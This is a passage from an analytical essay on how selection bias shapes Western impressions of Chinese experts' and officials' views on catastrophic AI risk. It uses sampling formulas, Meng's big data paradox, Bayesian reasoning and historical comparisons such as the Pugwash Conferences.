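Wang and colleagues found little in PLA journals on uncontrolled AI or on the spread of weapons of mass destruction, which was a main concern at the IDAIS meeting in London. People who distrust the dialogue voices can point out that IDAIS was set up to discuss these subjects. PLA authors and dialogue scientists do write about different things, but this doesn't establish that officers reject the scientists' warnings, and Rong and Hu repeated some of them.

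Others, including Brian Tse in comments to Channel NewsAsia, argue that Chinese and American experts largely agree on AI's risks but frame and rank them differently. In the military, this argument is strongest for the risk of escalation. Rong and Hu feared that AGI would reward whoever struck first, and Jiang feared automatic retaliation. Chinese diplomats discuss the same problem. Shen Jian, the ambassador for disarmament, told a United Nations meeting in June 2026 that military AI could raise the risk of miscalculation and that weapons should stay under human control. Officers could accept rules about nuclear command even if they have no views on superintelligence.

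The argument is much weaker for loss of control. An officer who worries that software will misidentify a ship wants better data and software, and he can stop worrying once it works, whereas a scientist who fears runaway AI may worry more as the system improves. Both might support careful testing today, but a proposal to halt training would divide them because it would deny the officer the better software he wants. The difference in ranking that Tse described also matters because a military that ranks runaway AI last will probably spend little on preventing it.

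### Which military texts reach English readers

Translators as well as censors shape what Western readers see of Chinese military writing. Chinascope, for example, summarised an article on AI in electronic warfare from the military page of *People's Daily* in January 2026. The article explained how false signals could make an enemy waste ammunition on decoys, and concluded that algorithms were becoming decisive in combat. Western readers who want to know what the PLA could do to them have good reason to want such texts in English, but someone who read only these would think that Chinese military authors see AI purely as a weapon.

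Rong and Hu's article attracted far less attention. According to its translator, an American newsletter noted it briefly two months after publication, and a specialist blog published a partial translation with errors after about a year. Someone studying Chinese ideas about AGI posted the fuller translation on a forum popular with AI safety researchers. Those readers could make the opposite mistake and assume that Chinese generals often discuss whether people can control AGI.

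News outlets gave different impressions of Chen's article by emphasizing different parts of it. Business Standard led with threats to political stability and critical infrastructure. In its report on the nuclear proposals, The Straits Times quoted only his remarks on war, but in another article it reported his warning that American models could endanger China's infrastructure. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) opened with his call for a system to prevent "risks related to artificial intelligence". In Chinese, Chen wrote of *anquan* risks, which Cowhig translated as "security risks". Without the word "security", an English reader could easily mistake Chen, the head of China's intelligence service, for an AI safety regulator.

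To find out how common concern about runaway AI is in PLA journals, a researcher would have to read every AI article in the same few journals over several years and count how many discuss loss of control.

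## How much a selected sample can show

Suppose 80 percent of the Chinese experts who reach Western readers are worried about catastrophic AI risk. The share among all Chinese AI experts might also be 80 percent, or it might be 10 percent, depending on how much more likely worried experts are to reach Western readers than other experts.

Let p be the share of all experts who are worried, and let r be how many times as likely a worried expert is to reach Western readers as an unworried one. The worried share among the people heard is then

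pr / (pr + 1 − p)

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 experts, 200 are worried and 800 are not. If one in fifty of the unworried experts reaches Western readers, those readers hear from 16 of them. If worried experts are sixteen times as likely to reach Western readers, 64 of them do. Worried experts then make up 64 of the 80 people heard, or 80 percent. All four hypothetical cases in the table produce the same figure.

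| Worried share of all experts (p) | How many times as likely worried experts are to reach Western readers (r) | Worried share among those heard |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1 | 80% |
| 50% | 4 | 80% |
| 20% | 16 | 80% |
| 10% | 36 | 80% |

Small advantages can multiply to produce a factor of sixteen. To be heard by Western observers, an expert usually needs foreign contacts, an invitation, a willingness to sign a public statement, and a journalist or translator who passes on the words. If worried experts are twice as likely as others to get through each of these four steps, they are sixteen times as likely to get through all of them.

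An observer who finds that 80 percent of the Chinese experts they hear are worried, and concludes that most Chinese experts are, is assuming that r is below 4, meaning that worried experts are less than four times as likely to be heard as the rest. That may be true, but it depends on how organisers, employers and journalists select speakers, and the experts' own words can't confirm it. Selection could also make experts seem less worried than they are. If employers let worried experts speak to foreigners only a quarter as often as the rest, a population split evenly would look only 20 percent worried.

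### How a small correlation becomes a large error

The statistician Xiao-Li Meng of Harvard University worked out a more general version of this problem. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, showed that the difference between a sample's average and the population's average is always the product of three numbers:

error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here f is the fraction of the population in the sample. The spread of views, σ, is their standard deviation. If everyone held the same view, σ would be zero and a sample of one person would be enough. ρ (rho) is the correlation, across the whole population, between being heard and being worried. It is positive if worried people are more likely to be heard and negative if they are less likely.

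If Western readers hear 50 of 10,000 Chinese AI experts, f is 0.005 and the square root is about 14.1. If 20 percent of the 10,000 are worried, σ for that yes-or-no view is √(0.2 × 0.8), or 0.4. The square root times σ is about 5.6, so each 0.01 of correlation shifts the result by about 5.6 percentage points.

When the correlation ρ is 0.05, the error is 28 points, and 48 percent of the people readers hear from are worried. When ρ is 0.14, the error is 79 points, and nearly everyone they hear from is worried. The correlation can't go much higher, because all fifty people are worried when it reaches about 0.142.

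Few people would notice a correlation of 0.05 in daily life, and Meng cites another statistician who called one of that size "extremely modest". A random draw of 50 people from the same 10,000 would typically produce a correlation of about 0.01 in either direction. With a correlation of 0.05, the 50 interlocutors are about as reliable a guide to the whole group as two people chosen at random.

About 48 percent of five hundred guests picked with the same preference for worried experts would still be worried, but the larger sample would look more convincing. Meng called this the Big Data Paradox: "The bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves." For the 2016 American presidential election, he estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between supporting Donald Trump and reporting it in a large survey. With that correlation, an estimate from 2.3 million people, 1 percent of eligible voters, would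 be no more accurate than one from a random sample of about 400.

Nobody can calculate ρ from the sample alone, because the sample contains only people who have been heard. Meng could calculate it only after the election, when he could measure the survey's error against the actual vote. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) similarly compares surveys of COVID-19 vaccination with benchmark figures. No such benchmark exists for what Chinese AI experts think about catastrophe.

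Statisticians often try to correct a lopsided sample by giving more weight to the kinds of people it has too few of. If a guest list includes only one company executive, for example, an analyst could count him many times over to represent the absent ones. But to choose the right weight, the analyst would need to know how likely each person was to be heard, and Meng points out that researchers never know this when they only partly understand how the sample came about. The executive may also have come because he thinks differently from other executives, in which case a larger weight would make the error worse.

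Meng also assumed that the recorded answers could be trusted, and *Big data, big problems* (2021) criticises his framework for leaving out every source of survey error except sampling bias. If interlocutors sound more worried to foreigners than they are, this audience effect is a source of error in addition to whatever error ρ produces.

### Twenty worried scientists at a dialogue

One can judge how much evidence a dialogue's guest list provides with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief. To update the odds between two possibilities, one multiplies them by how probable the evidence would be if the first were true, divided by how probable it would be if the second were true.

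Suppose China has 10,000 AI experts, and either 60 percent or 5 percent of them are worried about catastrophe. An organiser who wants twenty worried scientists has 6,000 to choose from in the first case and 500 in the second, and would very probably find twenty in either. If the chance of finding them is 95 percent in the first case and 90 percent in the second, the likelihood ratio is 1.06. A reader who began with even odds should then end up about 51 percent confident that worry is common.

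A person chosen at random who turned out to be worried would be much better evidence. That result is twelve times as likely if 60 percent of people are worried as if 5 percent are, so the same reader's confidence in the 60 percent figure would rise from 50 percent to 92 percent.

More statements from the same circle add little information. Twenty signatures on a text that the signatories negotiated together are not twenty independent opinions. According to Singer and colleagues, Andrew Yao said at the 2024 World AI Conference, of a future AI more powerful than people, that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". Yao is one of the few people who appear on guest list after guest list, and readers already knew he was worried. Another speech like that would only make them more certain of it.

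The guest list does rule out the possibility that almost no experts are worried. If only ten of the 10,000 were worried, an organiser could not find twenty worried experts to invite.

### Evidence that would tell the two Chinas apart

Organisers already have some of the most useful evidence, because they know who turned them down. Suppose they invited experts at random and only the worried ones accepted. To fill twenty places, they would need about 33 invitations if 60 percent of experts were worried, and about 400 if 5 percent were. In practice, organisers approach people whose views they know, and an expert may decline because of visa problems or a nervous employer. But organisers could publish how many people they invited, how many refused and the common reasons for refusing, without naming anyone. Outsiders would learn far more from that than from another list of signatories.

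Texts that Chinese experts write for each other, unprompted by foreigners, are also useful, as long as researchers don't choose them for their content. The 2021 paper by Gao Wen and his colleagues is an unprompted warning, but a keyword search could probably find one like it in either of the imagined Chinas. A random sample of Chinese papers and speeches about the future of AI would distinguish the two Chinas much better, because the share that discussed catastrophe would probably differ.

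Comparing an institution's English and Chinese material can help. In mid-2025 Singer and colleagues found that CnAISDA's website seemed to exist only in English. The organisation's English name puts "safety" before "development", but its Chinese name reverses the order. They suggested this might be a way to stress safety abroad while keeping development first at home. The difference is small, since both names include both words, but a foreign reader sees only the name that puts safety first.

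Actions that take a lot of effort or resources are better evidence of worry than words are, because people who aren't worried have less reason to take them. If a worried institution were three times as likely as an unworried one to test for extreme risks, a reader who gave even odds that an institution was worried would move to 75 percent on seeing its tests. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has developed such tests. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic, found the results similar to Anthropic's own. The tests take skilled people and computing power that the laboratory could have used to make its models more capable. A laboratory might also run them for prestige or because the state wanted it, so they are good evidence of effort but weaker evidence of worry.

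When Singer and colleagues studied CnAISDA, it seemed to have no budget, staff or research teams of its own, whereas Britain had given its AI safety institute £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff. A government deeply worried about AI risk might still have started with a cheap network, but one that mainly wanted a seat at foreign meetings would have had little reason to build more.

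### If the target population is the people who advise the state

People who defend the dialogues can accept this arithmetic and still argue that it concerns the wrong population. A small number of leaders decide China's AI policy on the advice of a somewhat larger number of experts, so a foreigner who wants to predict what the state will do should care about their views rather than those of 10,000 engineers.

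The reply is strong because a sample can cover much of a small population. Suppose that forty people seriously advise China's leaders on AI, that foreigners have heard twenty of them, and that sixteen of the twenty are worried. The share of all forty who are worried is then at least 40 percent, if none of the other twenty are, and at most 90 percent, if all of them are. That range is wide, but it holds however foreigners came to hear those twenty. In the earlier case of 50 people out of 10,000, with 40 of the 50 worried, the true share could be anywhere from 0.4 to 99.9 percent.

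The argument works only if the interlocutors are among the advisers, and several of them are. In 2018, Gao Wen lectured the Politburo on AI and sat on a committee that the government had formed to help carry out its national AI plan. Xue Lan, an outside adviser to the State Council, has lectured at Politburo study sessions three times, according to an anonymous contributor to ChinaTalk in 2025. He also chaired the science ministry's expert committee when it published its ethical norms for AI in 2021. Zeng Yi sits on a national committee on AI governance, and Xi Jinping has sent Yao a public letter praising his scientific work. A foreigner who talks to these four is certainly talking to people the state pays attention to.

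### Access and agreement

A lecture to the Politburo gives an expert less chance to persuade the leader than it might seem. ChinaTalk's contributor explained that Party officials choose the expert and work on the lecture with him until it suits the leader's priorities. One professor said his 2013 lecture took more than three months to prepare, and there can be up to three rehearsals. The sessions usually spread a view the leader already holds. When they do, the expert may have gained access because he agreed with the leader, and may not have influenced the leader's view.

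The lecturers are still useful as evidence, because if Xi chooses experts who think as he does, foreigners can learn something about him from his choices even if the experts never change his mind. The contributor thought Xi's chosen experts on AI resembled Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who warn of catastrophe, more than Yann LeCun, who doesn't. Gao and Zheng Nanning, the only two scientists to lecture the Politburo on AI by then, had both spoken about risks.

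But two people are a very small sample. If half of China's eligible senior scientists had ever said something similar, two picked at random would both have done so a quarter of the time. Zheng's warnings were also fairly general. He had called AI a double-edged sword and said that people had used technology to "cause disasters for humanity", which is very different from a warning about runaway machines. The Party may have chosen him for his work on computer vision and industrial robots, both of which fit its economic plans.

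The official report of Gao's session gives little sign that he warned about AI risk. In DigiChina's translation, he "explained the issue and discussed his opinions and suggestions", but the report doesn't describe them. Xi's remarks were mostly about technology, industry and public services. He gave one sentence to preventing risks and ensuring that AI is "secure, reliable, and controllable", and another to law and ethics.

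The Politburo also doesn't hear about AI very often. Only two of its study sessions between October 2018 and April 2025 were about AI. It must have held more than fifty in that time, since it holds one roughly every six weeks, according to a translator's note by CSET.

People with other priorities also have access to China's leaders. Tan Tieniu lectured the legislature's Standing Committee in the same week as Gao's session, and, according to CCAS, he wanted China to export its AI technology to developing countries. Liang Wenfeng met Premier Li Qiang and Xi in the weeks after DeepSeek released R1. Access alone doesn't show whose views shape Chinese policy, because Liang's meetings would then count as much as Xue's lectures.

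The government may also value the interlocutors partly because foreigners listen to them. Singer and colleagues thought the government supported CnAISDA mainly to take part in global discussions of AI. An adviser promoted for this reason has a real position and may use it well at home. But his promotion would show that Beijing wants a voice abroad, which it might want whether or not it feared AI.

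The official talks in Geneva in May 2024 were a chance to see which concerns the Chinese state would put first. According to Singer, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, while China sent foreign policy experts who wanted America to lift its export controls. Tech Policy Press credits the dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua with helping prepare the way for those talks. So the unofficial experts may have helped bring the two governments together without determining what China wanted to talk about. Singer thought China was taking extreme risks more seriously by 2026, and he recommended new talks limited to those risks.

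### Phrases that moved into Xi's speeches

Leaders rarely say who influenced them, so analysts look for experts' phrases in official texts. The best example is the call by Xue's committee in 2021 to "ensure that AI is always under human control", which Xi's initiative repeated two years later as "ensure that AI always remains under human control". Sheehan described the later wording as an echo of the committee's document that turned its principle into one endorsed by the top leadership.

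The wording is close enough that whoever drafted Xi's initiative may well have used the committee's text. But that person could have taken the phrase from a ministry document without sharing, or even knowing, the authors' reasons for it. Diplomats had also been discussing human control of autonomous weapons for years, so the committee wasn't the only possible source.

Experts can also pick up phrases from leaders. In 2019, Fu Ying led the drafting of AI principles that included making AI safe (or secure) and controllable. Xi had asked for AI to be "secure, reliable, and controllable" the year before. A reader who started with Fu's principles and then found similar words in later speeches by Xi might credit her with a phrase he had used first.

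The source of Xi's call in April 2025 for systems of monitoring, early warning and emergency response is harder to trace. Two months earlier, at its launch in Paris, CnAISDA had circulated a document that proposed "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that might pose catastrophic or existential risks. ChinaTalk's contributor concluded from the resemblance that the thinking of experts such as Yao and Xue was reaching the top of the Party. But Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI told DigiChina that the 2021 norms and a February 2025 revision of the national emergency plan had referred to similar mechanisms. Officials who deal with floods and epidemics could have come up with Xi's wording without help from AI scientists.

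In another case, Scott Singer told DigiChina that Xi had borrowed the term "global public good" from international statements such as the one IDAIS issued in Venice. ChinaTalk's contributor pointed out that Xi had actually said "international public good", which the state news agency Xinhua mistranslated into English. Xi may still have taken the phrase from the scientists, but he used it to make a different point. The scientists in Venice meant that every country gains when anyone makes AI safer, while Xi meant that AI itself could benefit humanity, in a passage about helping poorer countries to use it.

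### Soviet scientists at Pugwash

The Cold War offers a test of whether unrepresentative scientists can matter. Soviet and Western scientists began meeting at the Pugwash Conferences in 1957. The Soviet guests, who came with the approval of their Academy of Sciences and the Communist Party, were not representative of Soviet scientists, and were even less representative of Soviet generals.

Some of their ideas reached the Soviet leadership anyway. In September 1962 Soviet and American scientists at a Pugwash meeting proposed sealed automatic stations, or "black boxes", that would detect underground nuclear tests. That December the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev wrote to President Kennedy that he would accept automatic stations on Soviet territory. The two governments still couldn't agree on how many inspections to allow, and the treaty they signed in 1963 left underground tests legal.

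Soviet leaders took longer to accept limits on missile defence. In the mid-1960s American scientists argued to their Soviet colleagues that missile defences would drive both countries to build more missiles. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, rejected the same argument when American leaders made it in June 1967. Five years later the Soviet Union signed a treaty that strictly limited such defences. The scientists' conversations may have helped to persuade Soviet leaders, but so may the cost of the defences, their poor performance and the prospect of an American system.

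These cases support the reply from influence, because the Soviet scientists didn't need to be typical to be useful. But an American who assumed in 1967 that Kosygin agreed with the physicists at Pugwash would have been mistaken, even though Moscow later moved in their direction. Pugwash is also a selected case, remembered partly because some of its ideas ended up in negotiations. Most unofficial meetings that changed nothing are forgotten.

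The scientists who warn about AI also have a harder task in one respect than the scientists at Pugwash did. Soviet leaders already knew that nuclear weapons could kill millions, so the Pugwash scientists could concentrate on remedies. Yao and his colleagues must first persuade leaders that the danger is real.

### Pessimists choose their evidence too

The selection formula also applies to writers who expect the worst of China. Suppose 20 percent of Chinese experts are hawks who want to beat America in AI whatever the danger. If a pessimistic writer is sixteen times as likely to quote a hawk as anyone else, 80 percent of the Chinese experts the writer quotes will be hawks. An optimist and a pessimist could each select a group that mostly supports their view from the same 10,000 people, and quote everyone accurately.

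A pessimist could make a case by quoting the same speakers selectively. Sheehan reports that Chinese scholars and policy advisers often repeat an old Party saying, "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security." Quoting only that line from a worried professor could make him sound like a hawk. Xi's speeches can be summarized selectively too. The newsletter writer Bill Bishop (2018) took Xi's remarks at Gao's session to mean that the Party saw AI as the main technological battleground of the future, and that the winner would gain huge economic, social and military advantages. His summary fairly reflects most of the official report, but it omits Xi's mention of risks.

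Specialists read the report of the 2025 session in equally different ways. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society wrote for DigiChina that for Xi and the Politburo it was "game on for AI supremacy". Singer, in the same collection, called Xi's remarks his "most direct acknowledgment of AI safety concerns to date". Both readings had support in the report, since Xi had asked for home-grown chips and software as well as systems to warn of danger. Someone arguing for or against cooperation could quote whichever specialist suited the argument.

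Pessimists can select from history too. Critics of talks with China can point out that Beijing suspended military, police and climate talks after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022. They can add that a 2015 promise not to steal commercial secrets by hacking soon failed. These cases prove that talks with China can fail, but we can't tell from them how often, because a list of failures, like a list of worried scientists, leaves out the other cases.

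### A poll of former officials and dialogue participants

Westerners who take part in dialogues may be as unusual as the Chinese experts they meet. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, tested this in a small poll published in ChinaTalk in September 2026. He questioned seven former American officials who had taken part in government talks with China under Presidents Obama, Trump or Biden, and six people involved in Track II dialogues on AI safety. They rated twelve possible topics for official talks from 1 to 5 on how likely the talks were to make real progress and on how much the topic mattered.

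Both groups broadly agreed that cooperation would be valuable, but they differed over what was feasible. The former officials thought productive talks were more likely than not on only two topics. One was nuclear risk, on which the two governments had already reached an agreement under Biden. The other was using new AI models to fix weaknesses in open-source software. The dialogue participants were more hopeful about nearly every topic and considered the topics more urgent.

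Selection could explain some of this difference. People who think talks with China are pointless are unlikely to organise them, so dialogue participants will probably be more hopeful than Western experts in general. The former officials were selected differently. They spent years in negotiations that often broke down over Taiwan or trade, and may expect AI talks to go the same way. Their experience might make them better judges of what the two governments will do, but the dialogue participants may know more about what Chinese AI experts would accept.

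Thirteen people can't settle which group is right. Kimmel found the officials among his own professional contacts, and the dialogue participants through contacts and referrals, so his sample has the same selection bias it was meant to check. With seven officials, one person changing a rating from 2 to 4 would raise their average by almost 0.3 points, enough to move a borderline topic across the threshold. He also asked no Chinese officials, even though what was feasible would depend on their willingness to talk.

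The four topics that ranked highest on feasibility and value combined were AI's role in chemical, biological, nuclear and similar threats; controls on what models can do in biology; dangers from non-state actors; and nuclear risk. All four are mainly about what people might do with dangerous weapons or technology, and loss of control is not among them.
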